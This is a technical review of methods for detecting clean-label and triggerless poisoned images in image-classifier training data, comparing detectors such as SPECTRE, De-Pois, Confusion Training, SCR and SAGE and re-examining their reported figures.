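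SPECTRE looks for an unusual direction in each class's features. The features of clean frogs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so SPECTRE rescales them to make the spread equal in every direction. To do this, it estimates each class's average and spread by methods that a few odd examples can't distort much. After rescaling, a group of poisons that all differ slightly in the same way stands out, and SPECTRE removes the images with the highest outlier scores. If each poison has its own perturbation, there may be no common direction to find.

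An older method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the features vary most, without the rescaling. Zeng and colleagues used it in reverse, to select the 100 least suspicious images from a class in which 10% were feature-collision poisons. Only 87 of the 100 were clean, fewer than the 90 expected from a random choice. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that clean-label poisons lie in or near the normal range of the data, so simple label checks and basic spectral filters miss them.

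Sources disagree on whether SPECTRE needs trusted data. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, say that it uses clean samples, but Dey and Islam ran it for a defender who had none. Both groups agree that it needs a rough estimate of the number of poisons to set how many images to remove. Dey and Islam had no such estimate, so they had it delete 20% of every class, which stopped their label-changing attack.

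FLARE collects unusual activations from all the hidden layers, on the grounds that different attacks are visible at different depths. It selects some of these dimensions, splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one as poisoned. This relies on poisons resembling each other more consistently than clean images do, which is plausible when they share a trigger. Triggerless poisons have separately optimised perturbations, so they may not resemble each other consistently. If the split follows a natural division in the data instead, FLARE will discard a large group of clean images.

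### Searching by gradient and loss

EPIC uses each example's gradient instead of its position in feature space. During training, it repeatedly clusters the examples by gradient and drops those that are isolated. It relies on effective poisons pulling the model in a direction that few clean examples share. The gradient matching attack doesn't need any isolated examples, because only the combined gradient of hundreds of poisons has to point toward the attacker's goal. That may be why EPIC caught so few of these poisons in Han and colleagues' tests.

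Meta-Sift, the splitting method of Zeng and colleagues, relies on each example's loss. Trying every possible split of 50,000 images is impossible, so the program gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead:

1. It trains a classifier briefly on all the data.
2. It makes a trial update to the classifier, in which images with a higher weight count for more.
3. It adjusts a small second network, which sets the weights, so that images with low weights are the ones the updated classifier predicts badly.
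4. It updates the classifier properly with the new weights, and repeats steps 2 to 4 on the next batch until it has gone through the data once.

The program does this several times from different random starts. It then scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, averages the weights and keeps the highest-scoring images in each class.

A classifier trained on clean images has a large loss on a mislabelled truck, but may have hardly any on a slightly altered frog labelled "frog", because it still recognises the frog. Zeng and colleagues saw this difference on a traffic-sign dataset. Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had changed labels, but only about 2,000 before its precision dropped when the attacker had used Narcissus.

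Meta-Sift is meant to pick out clean images, and it can do this well without ranking the rest correctly. Han and colleagues instead used its ranking to discard the 1,000 lowest-scoring images, so its low recall in their tests is weak evidence of how well it picks out clean ones.

Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, records each example's loss over the course of training, converts the later part of the record into a frequency spectrum and flags examples whose spectra are outliers. They reason that a model learns the backdoor as a separate task from ordinary classification, so the loss on the poisons fluctuates differently. They report recall of at least 95.5% in all their tests, which include Narcissus, with no more than 0.61% of clean images flagged. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, those limits would mean removing about 478 poisons and 302 clean images, a precision of 61%. Triggerless poisons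 are harder for this approach to detect, because the model has only one extra input to learn and no trigger recurs across the poisons.

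## What can a detector do with trusted clean examples alone?

The simplest detector with a trusted clean set measures how far each training image lies from the trusted images of its class in feature space, and flags the most distant ones. This needs no knowledge of the attack, but it also flags rare, harmless images. Suppose the detector catches all 500 poisons in a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set, and 2% of the clean images lie as far out as the poisons do. It also flags 990 clean images, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

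A larger trusted set covers more of the ordinary variation in a class, which reduces this problem but raises the cost of verification.

### From 100 clean images to 10,000

Han and colleagues list the amounts of verified clean data that earlier defences used:

| Defence | Clean examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 | Flag images that carry a trigger |
| MW-Net | 100 | Train a model despite wrong labels |
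| MNTD | 1,000 | Judge whether a finished model has a backdoor |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | Work out the trigger from a model and remove the backdoor |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | Remove a backdoor from a model |
| De-Pois | 20% of the training set | Flag poisoned examples |

Only the frequency detector and De-Pois look for poisoned examples, so the other numbers say little about what detection needs.

The frequency detector comes from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021). Any image can be written as a sum of waves, and the waves that vary fastest make up its high-frequency detail, such as the edge of a pasted patch. The paper reports that many triggers leave strong high-frequency traces that natural images lack, so a detector can look for them. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, 100 clean CIFAR-10 images were enough to catch 99.95% of the poisons from BadNets, which pastes a patch on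 images and changes their labels. However, a single poison among the 100 ruined the detector. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* also showed how to design triggers that don't leave these traces.

*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) detects poisoned images without looking for any particular trace. It uses the trusted images to train a generator, a network that produces artificial images of each class, and adds these to the trusted images until the set is as large as the original training set. It then trains a second pair of networks, one that produces images and one that scores how real they look, and uses the scoring network as the detector. On CIFAR-10, the enlarged clean set had a mean score of −0.573 and a standard deviation of 0.211. De-Pois flagged any image that scored below −0.986, which is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

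Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois against the convex polytope attack, with one poison for every five clean images. With 20% of CIFAR-10 as the trusted set, they report an accuracy of 0.869, a recall of 0.938 and an F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.923. These numbers are consistent only if about 84% of the test images are positives. Clean images made up 83%, so the "recall" must be the share of clean images that De-Pois kept. By the same arithmetic, it caught about half of the poisons. Deep k-NN, which uses no trusted examples, caught about 83% in the same test.

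The false positives would also matter more at a realistic poisoning rate. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a detector with these error rates would discard about 3,070 clean images to remove about 260 poisons.

De-Pois gets worse as the trusted share shrinks. Against the convex polytope attack, its accuracy was 0.927 with 30% of the data trusted and 0.756 with 5%. When Chen and colleagues reduced the share from 5% to 0.5%, accuracy and F1-score fell from roughly 90% to 70%, averaged over CIFAR-10 and two small non-image datasets. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% is 250 images, or about 25 per class, which is very little for a network that has to learn to generate images.

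### Comparing an image with the centre of each class

The batch-normalisation detector in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* compares each image with a summary of each class, so it doesn't need to generate images. It computes the summaries from the whole dataset, including the poisoned images. A defender with a trusted clean set could compute them from that set instead, though the paper doesn't test this.

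With μ and σ² for the mean and variance recorded at each layer, the distance from an image x to a class y is

d(x, y) = Σ γᵢ [β D(μᵢ(x), μᵢ(y)) + (1 − β) D(σᵢ²(x), σᵢ²(y))]

The sum runs over the layers. D is 1 minus the cosine similarity, γᵢ is the weight of layer i, and β sets how much the means count relative to the variances.

Including poisons in the summaries does less harm than one might expect. In the main experiment, the attacker altered images of ships so that a model would label a frog "ship". Each class had 50 clean images, and poisons made up 14% of the data, so there were more poisoned ships than clean ones. Put frogs at 0 on a line and clean ships at 1, and suppose that 70 poisoned ships have moved to 0. The average of the images labelled "ship" is then 50/120, or 0.42. The poisons are still nearer to the frog average than to the ship average, and the clean ships are still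 nearer to the ship average, so the detector classifies both correctly. A vote among the poisons' neighbours could instead label the poisons "ship".

Most of the poisons that stayed near the ships failed to affect the model. Feature collision produced many of these failures, and gradient matching produced hardly any. The method also worked when the feature extractor was trained on CINIC-10, a larger image collection with the same ten classes. In that test, no attack succeeded more than 4.4% of the time, even though the attacker knew that extractor too.

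### Confusion Training

A detector can also use trusted clean images to disrupt training. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) propose deliberately mislabeling clean images and mixing them into the training data.

Suppose the poisoned images labelled "frog" all carry a small checkerboard. A model can learn to associate both frog shapes and checkerboards with that label. The defender keeps adding trusted frog images to the training data with changing wrong labels, such as "truck" and "ship". These contradict what the model learns from frog shapes, but none contains a checkerboard, so the model still associates checkerboards with "frog". After enough of this training, the model fits clean images poorly and poisoned ones well. The detector therefore flags the images whose labels the model still predicts easily.

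Qi and colleagues report that the method works on large datasets, on malware as well as images, and that it withstood several attacks designed against it. Later tests by other researchers gave less consistent results. Gao and colleagues found that the method failed against Narcissus. The Narcissus trigger acts as a very strong sign of the class, so training that disrupts such signs may disrupt the trigger too.

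Confusion Training also seems to require retraining the whole network. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave it 1,000 clean images but trained only the last layers on top of a frozen feature extractor. It found none of the poisons from BadNets or Blended, both backdoor attacks that change labels. Many clean images still had very low loss after the confusing phase, so low loss no longer distinguished the poisons.

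### SCR looks for a shift that many images share

Images with the same trigger should differ from clean frogs in similar ways, while an unusual clean frog is generally unusual in its own way. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to tell them apart. Its method, semantic counterfactual residualization, subtracts from each image whatever clean images of its class can explain, then checks whether many of the remainders point in the same direction.

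The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect dataset and takes each image's features from one of the classifier's later layers. The defender deliberately trains on the suspect data because a model that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, and this response shows in its features.

**Rebuilding the features.** Let hᵢ be the features of image i, and let hⱼʳ be those of trusted image j in the same class. SCR finds the weighted average of the trusted features that comes closest to hᵢ:

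minimise ‖hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼʳ‖² + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ², with every αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

Each image has its own weights αᵢⱼ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the rebuilt features are a weighted average of the trusted images' features. The λ term discourages putting all the weight on one trusted image.

**Taking the residual.** The residual is what the weighted average fails to explain:

rᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼʳ

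Suppose images have only three features, λ is zero, and three trusted frogs lie at (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). An ordinary frog at (1, 1, 0) is half of the first plus a quarter of each of the others, so its residual is zero. If a trigger adds 3 to the third feature, the frog moves to (1, 1, 3) and its residual becomes (0, 0, 3). An odd but clean frog at (−3, 1, 0) has (0, 1, 0) as its closest match, which leaves a residual of (−3, 0, 0). The two residuals are equally long, so a detector that used only length could not tell the poison from the odd frog. But other triggered frogs will also have residuals near (0, 0, 3), while those of other odd frogs will point in various directions.

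**Estimating the shared shift.** For each class c, SCR describes the residuals as a mixture of two groups:

p(r | c) = (1 − π_c) N(r; 0, I) + π_c N(r; u_c, I)

N(r; m, I) is a normal distribution centred on m with the same spread in every direction. One group of residuals is centred on zero, as clean residuals should be, and the other on an unknown shift u_c. The share of residuals in the shifted group is π_c. The standard expectation-maximisation procedure estimates u_c and π_c by alternately estimating which residuals belong to the shifted group and recalculating that group's centre and share.

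**Screening the classes.** Clean classes can also have a shared shift, for instance because many frogs were photographed on leaves that the trusted set lacks. SCR therefore compares the strength of the shift across classes:

U_c = ‖u_c‖ / √d

Z_c = (U_c − median of U) / MAD

Here d is the number of features, and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a class's strength and the median strength. A small minimum value for MAD prevents division by zero. The detector searches a class for poisons only if its Z_c is above 10. If the median strength is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.01, a class at 0.25 scores 5 and keeps all its images, while a class at 0.35 scores 15 and is searched.

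**Scoring the images.** In the remaining classes, each image's score is the length of its residual along the shared shift:

sᵢ = (u_c / ‖u_c‖) · rᵢ

In the example with three features, the triggered frog scores 3 and the odd frog scores 0.

### Setting the threshold

SCR still needs to know how high a clean image's score can be. It rebuilds each trusted image from the other trusted images of its class, since an image could rebuild itself perfectly, and scores the residuals in the same way. The threshold for a class with m trusted images is

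τ_c = s̄ + t σ̂ √(1 + 1/m)

where s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the trusted scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from few examples. Yang and colleagues choose t so that, if the scores are normally distributed, a clean image has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold.

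| Trusted images in the class | t | √(1 + 1/m) | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.96 | 1.155 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1.095 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 1.049 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 1.017 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.40 | 1.010 | 2.4 |

Recall falls when the trusted set is very small. One reason is that a poison scoring five standard deviations above the mean goes undetected with 3 trusted images but not with 5. Another is that three frog images can't represent the variety of frogs, so more of the ordinary variation stays in the residuals and obscures the shift. Yang and colleagues tested 3 to 50 trusted images per class and found recall largely stopped improving at about 30. Larger sets mainly reduced false positives.

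### Results on clean-label backdoors

Eight of the twelve backdoor attacks in the tests change labels, and the other four are clean-label. SIG adds a wave pattern to images of the base class. LC (label-consistent) first distorts the images to make their natural features harder to learn. BAAT uses a visual attribute as the trigger, so the altered pixels differ from image to image. COMBAT trains a network to generate the trigger. The precision in the table follows from the other figures and the dataset sizes.

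| Attack | Dataset | Share of base class poisoned | Recall | Share of clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAT | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 2.44% | 29% |
| COMBAT | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 99.96% | 0.74% | 88% |
| LC | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 1.52% | 40% |
| SIG | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 1.72% | 37% |
| BAAT | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 100% | 0.11% | 48% |
| BAAT | Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 100% | 0.27% | 48% |

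Averaged over all attacks, SCR found 99.71% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 and flagged 1.96% of the clean images. These rates were 99.87% and 0.43% on CIFAR-100, and 99.81% and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet averages come mostly from label-changing attacks, because Yang and colleagues kept only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence, and BAAT was the only clean-label attack that did so on those two datasets.

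SCR's lead over other detectors is also smaller on clean-label attacks than it is on average. With the same 30 clean images per class, Confusion Training averaged 80% recall on CIFAR-10 but found at least 90.8% of the poisons from each of the four clean-label attacks. Beatrix, which compares an image's feature correlations with those of clean images, found at least 89.6% from each. SCR's lead is clearer on Tiny ImageNet, where it found every BAAT poison while Confusion Training and Beatrix found none.

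The overall false positive rate of about 2% understates the problem. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, only the base class passed the screening, so all of the roughly 1,210 false positives must have come from that class. SCR discarded about 27% of the class's 4,500 clean images, although the threshold was supposed to limit this to 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, SCR flagged about 270 clean images, but the base class had only 250, so at least one other class must have passed the screening in some runs.

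Discarding these images did only modest damage to the retrained models. Attack success averaged less than 1% on all three datasets. Compared with removing exactly the poisons, overall accuracy was about the same and accuracy on the base class was 2 to 4 points lower. That difference is hard to interpret, because models trained on the original, unpoisoned data did slightly worse on the base class than SCR's models in two of the three datasets.

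### Which parts of SCR do the work?

Yang and colleagues also replaced or removed one part of SCR at a time. The figures are averages over all the attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Recall | Share of clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7% | 2.0% |
| Compare with the average of all trusted images in the class | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| Compare with the average of the five nearest trusted images | 80.1% | 0.4% |
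| Compare with the single nearest trusted image | 18.1% | 0.2% |
| Score by length of residual | 70.2% | 0.7% |
| No screening of classes | 99.8% | 47.1% |

Comparing with only the single nearest image detected no poisoned images on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It also flagged almost no clean images, which suggests that the base class usually did not pass the screening. One trusted image explains so little of another image from the same class that every class has large residuals, and the poisoned class no longer stands out.

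Scoring by length comes closest to simply measuring how far an image differs from clean data. It found 70% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 but only 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet, even though it still used the shared shift to choose which classes to search.

Without the screening, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images, depending on the dataset. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the direction of the shift to the images under inspection, so the direction can reflect any accidental pattern among them. Those images then score high along that direction, but the trusted images, which were not used to fit it, do not. The same bias probably explains why SCR discards far more than 1% of the clean images in a class that passes the screening. When the dataset contained no poisons, no class passed, and SCR removed nothing.

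### What SCR requires

Thirty trusted images per class is a small total only when there are few classes. The total is 300 images on CIFAR-10, 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet. The last two are each 6% of the training set, a larger share than the 5% at which De-Pois already struggled. Meta-Sift could probably supply the images for CIFAR-10, but not when half of a class is poisoned, as in the COMBAT test. SCR also needs trusted images from every class it inspects, because it rebuilds each image from others with the same label.

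The screening assumes that the attacker has poisoned only one class. If several classes contain poisons, their shifts raise the median and the MAD, so each poisoned class stands out less. A few poisoned classes among 200 might make little difference, but five out of ten could keep one another from being detected. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several classes to future work.

The tests of SCR covered only backdoors, including one designed to evade it, and did not include Narcissus or Wicked Oddities. Triggerless poisons might still share a shift. Bullseye polytope moves many frog images toward the same airplane image in feature space, so their residuals could point in roughly the same direction. But SCR takes its features from a model trained on the poisons, and that model may place those frogs back among the other frogs. Gradient-matching poisons were hard to tell from clean images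 in such a model's features.

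## How can a detector use a handful of verified poisons as well?

A defender with verified poisons and verified clean images could train an ordinary classifier to separate the two, then run it on the rest of the data, but the small size of the trusted set makes this difficult. The default set of Han and colleagues has 22 images, 20 clean and 2 poisoned.

Suppose a feature extractor turns each of these images into 256 numbers, and the defender fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The boundary has 257 adjustable numbers, which is enough to separate almost any of the 231 possible pairs of images from the other 20. Labeling two images "poisoned" at random would also produce a boundary that makes no errors on the trusted set, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the boundary detects poisoning. Training a whole network on the 22 images would make this overfitting worse.

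Shorter vectors would give the boundary less freedom, but Han and colleagues argue that they would also lose the evidence of poisoning. A clean-label poison differs from a clean image only in small details, and features need many numbers to preserve those details. SAGE therefore learns from a separate dataset how to compare images, and fits nothing to the trusted set. It then scores each suspect image by its similarity to the 22 trusted ones.

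### Averaging instead of fitting

The scoring rule is a form of Nadaraya-Watson regression, which takes its name from two papers of the same year, Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*. It predicts an unknown value at a point x by averaging the known values Yᵢ at other points Xᵢ, with more weight on the nearer ones:

m(x) = Σᵢ K(x − Xᵢ) Yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x − Xⱼ)

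The function K, called the kernel, is large for near points and small for distant ones. Dividing by the sum of the kernels makes the weights add up to 1. If three known points have the values 1, 0 and 0, and their kernels are 4, 1 and 1, the prediction is 4/6, or 0.67.

*Kernel regression estimation*, an online statistics text, derives the formula from an estimate of how common each combination of x and Y is. The estimate places a small bump at every observed pair and adds up the bumps. Under this estimate, the average Y at a given x is the weighted average above.

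*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes how the same rule can classify by averaging labels instead of numerical values. The result is treated as the probability of each label. If "poisoned" is labeled 1 and "clean" is labeled 0, the 0.67 in the example becomes the estimated probability that the image is a poison.

The rule doesn't fit a boundary, so it can't bend one to match the 22 examples. It can still be wrong when those examples are unrepresentative of the data. Nadaraya studied how the estimate behaves as the sample grows without limit, and such results give little assurance that it is reliable with only two poisons.

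### What Matching Networks added

The method depends on whether examples that are close together are similar in the way that matters. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) trained a feature extractor specifically for use with a weighted average. The task was to recognise a class absent from the training data, given one or a few labelled examples, called the support set.

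The simplest form of their kernel is the exponential of the cosine similarity between two feature vectors. They trained the network on many small problems that resembled the final test, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". For each problem they picked a few classes, drew a support set and some further images from those classes, and adjusted the network to label the further images correctly by comparing them with the support set.

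A Matching Network worked well on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Given one drawing of each of five new characters, it recognised 98.1% of other drawings. Features from an ordinary classifier, compared by cosine similarity in the same way, gave 80.0%. On small photographs the gain was more modest, from 36.6% to 41.2%.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested fitting a new classification layer to the few labelled examples. On Omniglot, this raised accuracy with one example per character from 80.0% to 86.0%. They warn of "massive overfitting" when tuning on these examples, but found that a heavily regularised network, meaning one whose training discourages extreme solutions, could still gain from it. Han and colleagues' claim that a fitted classifier would fail on their own trusted set is plausible, but they never tested it. A strongly regularised classifier would be an obvious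 baseline.

Later work suggests that averaging reduces accuracy only slightly, even on an ordinary task. In *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, Wang and Sabuncu (2022) replaced a network's last layer with a weighted average of labels. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) misclassified 28.4% of test images when it compared each one with a single random example per class, and 26.9% when it used the usual fitted layer.

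They also point out that a weighted average makes it easy to see which example was responsible for a prediction. If one reference image has weight w and label y, removing it changes the prediction f to (f − wy) / (1 − w). Suppose SAGE gives an image a score of 0.6, with 0.5 coming from one verified poison and 0.1 from the other. Without the first poison, the score would be (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2. A defender who doubts that a poison was verified correctly could use this formula to find every flag that depends on it. Han and colleagues don't report such a check, but it would take almost no extra computation.

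### Training the extractor on CIFAR-100

SAGE's extractor is a ResNet-18 with two further layers on top. The ResNet-18 turns an image into 512 numbers, r, which the added layers convert into the final 256, z:

z = W₂ σ(BN(W₁ r + b₁)) + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are adjustable weights, BN is batch normalisation, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1.

Han and colleagues train all of this from random starting weights on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes give the extractor many kinds of object to tell apart. Besides the 22 trusted examples, a SAGE defender therefore needs 50,000 correctly labelled images for the extractor, from a source the attacker hasn't reached.

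Each training step goes as follows.

1. The program draws four groups of 200 images, each with two images from every class.
2. One group serves as the reference set R, and the program treats its labels as known. The other 600 images are the queries, Q, whose labels it must predict.
3. The extractor turns all 800 images into vectors, and the program computes the cosine similarity between each query and each reference.
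4. The program predicts each query's label as a weighted average of the reference labels:

ŷᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)) yⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))

5. It compares the predictions with the queries' true labels and adjusts the extractor's weights to reduce the error.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until each group has served once as the reference set.

Here yⱼ is a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 for the class of reference image j and a 0 for every other class, so ŷᵢ gives a probability for each class. The error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log pᵢ over the queries, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of query i's true class.

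The scale τ (tau) sets how much more weight nearer references get. At τ = 0, every reference has the same weight. As τ grows, the average approaches the label of the nearest reference. Han and colleagues start τ at 1 and let training adjust it together with the extractor.

Suppose τ is 13, and a picture of a bicycle has a similarity of 0.7 to the two bicycles in the reference set and 0.5 to the other 198 images. Each bicycle gets about 13 times the weight of any other image, but there are 99 times as many others, so the predicted probability of "bicycle" is only 12%. If training lowers the similarity to the other images to 0.3, the probability rises to 65%. Over 200 passes through the data, training pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

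The reference set must include every class because the average can only give weight to labels that are there. If the set has no bicycles, a bicycle image gets a probability of zero for its true class, and no change to the features can raise it. Han and colleagues write that most queries would have this problem under a uniform random split, but that depends on the size of the reference set. A random draw of 22 images would miss a given class 80% of the time, and a draw of 200 would miss it 13% of the time. Drawing two images from every class avoids the problem, though a similar one arises later when the trusted set leaves out classes.

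### Scoring the suspect images

At detection time, the extractor and τ stay fixed. The trusted set G takes the place of the reference set, and each trusted image's class label gives way to a poison indicator gⱼ, which is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. Every other training image becomes a query, with the score

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ))

where the sums run over G. SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5, which means that the two poisons together carry at least half of the weight. Training the extractor took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and scoring the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 took 4 minutes.

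The default trusted set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons from the base class. If an image is equally similar to all 22, its score is 2/22, or 0.09, and SAGE keeps it. Now suppose that its similarity is a to both poisons and b to all 20 clean images. The score is then

ĝ = 2e^(τa) / (2e^(τa) + 20e^(τb)) = 1 / (1 + 10e^(−τ(a − b)))

This reaches 0.5 when a − b = ln(10)/τ. The poisons are outnumbered ten to one, so the image must be similar enough to them to offset that.

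The required gap therefore depends on how many clean and poisoned images the defender happened to verify. With 5 poisons and 20 clean images, it is ln(4)/τ, about 40% smaller than the default. A set with two poisons and 400 clean images, two from each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, would need a gap of ln(200)/τ, more than twice the default. SAGE's criterion for a poison thus becomes stricter or looser even though the threshold stays at 0.5 in all three cases.

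For the same reason, it's risky to read the score as a probability, although Han and colleagues describe it as an estimated one. The Nadaraya-Watson derivation treats the known examples as a random sample of the data, but 9% of the images in the default trusted set are poisons, compared with 1% in the poisoned CIFAR-10. Even if the weights perfectly measured how common poisons and clean images are around a given point, an image with a score of 0.5 would have about a 9% chance of being a poison. 0.5 may still be a sensible threshold, since losing ten clean images usually does less harm than keeping one poison.

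### The hard comparison is within the base class

A sample's similarity varies across the clean examples. A clean frog should resemble the two trusted clean frogs much more than the trusted trucks and ships. If frog is the base class, the two verified poisons are also frogs.

A clean frog might have a similarity of 0.8 to each of the two clean frogs and two poisoned frogs, and 0.1 to the other 18 images. At τ = 13 the other 18 have almost no weight, and the score is just under 0.5. If the frog's similarity to the poisoned frogs were 0.82 instead, its score would rise to 0.56 and SAGE would discard it. The ten-to-one disadvantage therefore protects trucks and ships but does little for frogs. To keep clean frogs, SAGE depends on the extractor to place the poisoned frogs away from them.

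Poisoned and clean frogs are apparently separated in feature space. If they were mixed, SAGE would probably discard about half of the 4,500 clean frogs, but in the triggerless tests on CIFAR-10 it discarded about 270 to 510 clean images from all classes combined.

It is less clear why the extractor separates poisons from clean images. Its training rewards it for placing all pictures of the same class together, which should make it ignore small changes to a frog. A plausible explanation is that the perturbations leave a common texture that shifts the features in a similar way, so the poisons end up near each other. Han and colleagues report that the extractor separates the two groups in their tests, but they don't report the similarities between images. The average similarity between two poisons, and between a poison and a clean image of the base class, would show how far apart the groups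 are.

The rule also ignores the class label of the image it is scoring. A clean airplane can be flagged if it lies near the verified poisons, even though both are labeled "frog". A defender who is confident that the attacker used only one base class could identify that class from the verified poisons' labels and keep any flagged image with a different label. This would remove some false positives without missing any more poisons. Han and colleagues don't test this.

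### Two values for the scale

Han and colleagues report two very different values of τ for what appears to be the same extractor. In all experiments, they use an extractor with 256 outputs and a reference set of 200 images during training. An appendix table comparing extractors with 64, 128, 256 and 512 outputs lists τ = 13.05 and 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the one with 256. Another table, comparing reference set sizes, lists τ = 3.53 and 73.5% accuracy for 200 images.

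The choice greatly affects the gap, which is ln(10)/13.05 = 0.18 with one option and ln(10)/3.53 = 0.65 with the other. The next table shows an image's score in the simple case where similarities are uniform within each group.

| Extra similarity to the poisons | Score at τ = 13.05 | Score at τ = 3.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
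| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

At 13.05, SAGE flags images that are moderately closer to the poisons than to the clean examples, whereas at 3.53 it flags only those that are much closer. The clean frog in the earlier example would also be less likely to be discarded at 3.53, because the other 18 images would keep some weight. Its score would be 0.36 instead of almost 0.5, and its similarity to the poisons would have to rise by about 0.16 before SAGE discarded it.

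Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since τ stays between 13.0 and 13.6 for all four output sizes in the first table. The second table may come from shorter training or a different set-up. At τ = 3.53, even a query identical to both references of its own class, and at right angles to the other 198, would give the correct class a probability of only 26%. Training adjusts τ to reduce the loss, which here would mean raising it, so 13.05 looks more like the result of complete training. This is a guess, and the paper doesn't state which value it used for its detection results. A smaller inconsistency is that the text says τ is largest with 256 outputs, while the table has the largest value at 64.

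It is also unclear whether either value of τ suits a trusted set of 22. Han and colleagues warn that τ is tuned to the size of the reference set in training and could be badly set if the size at detection is very different, but their own reference set is nine times as large as their trusted set. In training, two references from the correct class are weighed against 198 others, so a probability of 0.5 requires a gap of ln(99)/τ, or 0.35 at τ = 13.05. At detection, the required gap is half that.

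### Train an extractor or download one?

Han and colleagues train a feature extractor instead of downloading a large pretrained model, for two reasons. They write that pretrained models are optimised for a linear classifier on top of their features, whereas SAGE compares features by cosine similarity. Training an extractor also lets them choose the length of its output.

Their evidence for the second reason is a comparison of output sizes, in which accuracy at recognising clean CIFAR-100 images ranged from 70.2% with 64 numbers to 73.3% with 256. But the size that is best for recognising these images may not be the best for finding poisons. They offer no evidence for the first reason. They didn't test a pretrained model or a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way, which would have isolated the effect of their training method.

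Matching Networks provide some indirect support, since their features usually did better than those of an ordinary classifier. But when Vinyals and colleagues trained on ImageNet without any dogs and then tested on telling dog breeds apart, the Matching Network scored 58.8% and the ordinary classifier's features scored 59.8%. The researchers suggest that training on random mixtures of classes prepares a model poorly for fine distinctions. SAGE's extractor also trains on mixtures of quite different classes, and telling an altered frog from an unaltered one is a much finer distinction than telling a terrier from a spaniel.

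The argument about linear classifiers doesn't cover every pretrained model either. DINOv2 learns without labels, and Dey and Islam got good results using cosine similarity to compare its features. The smaller version they used gives 384 numbers per image, not many more than SAGE's 256. With these features, a detector that compares each image with the average of every class removed the backdoor for one pair of classes by deleting 6% of the data. On three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived.

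Working with speech, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks* that features learned without labels can help detect poisons even when they are learned from the poisoned data. Their attacker added a quiet clap to recordings of spoken words and changed the labels to "left". The researchers trained DINO, an earlier method of the same family, on these recordings without the labels, grouped the resulting features into 1,000 clusters and discarded every recording whose label was in the minority in its cluster. This removed 99.6% of the poisons and 7.4% of the clean recordings. Activation clustering, which used features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, removed 4.2% of the poisons.

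In both of those studies the attacker changed labels, so a good extractor exposed the poisons by recognising what each example contained. That doesn't work for clean-label poisons, whose labels match their content, so SAGE needs features that still respond to the attacker's changes. A small network trained for half an hour may respond to those changes more than a large pretrained one does, which would be a better reason to train a small network than either of the reasons in the paper.

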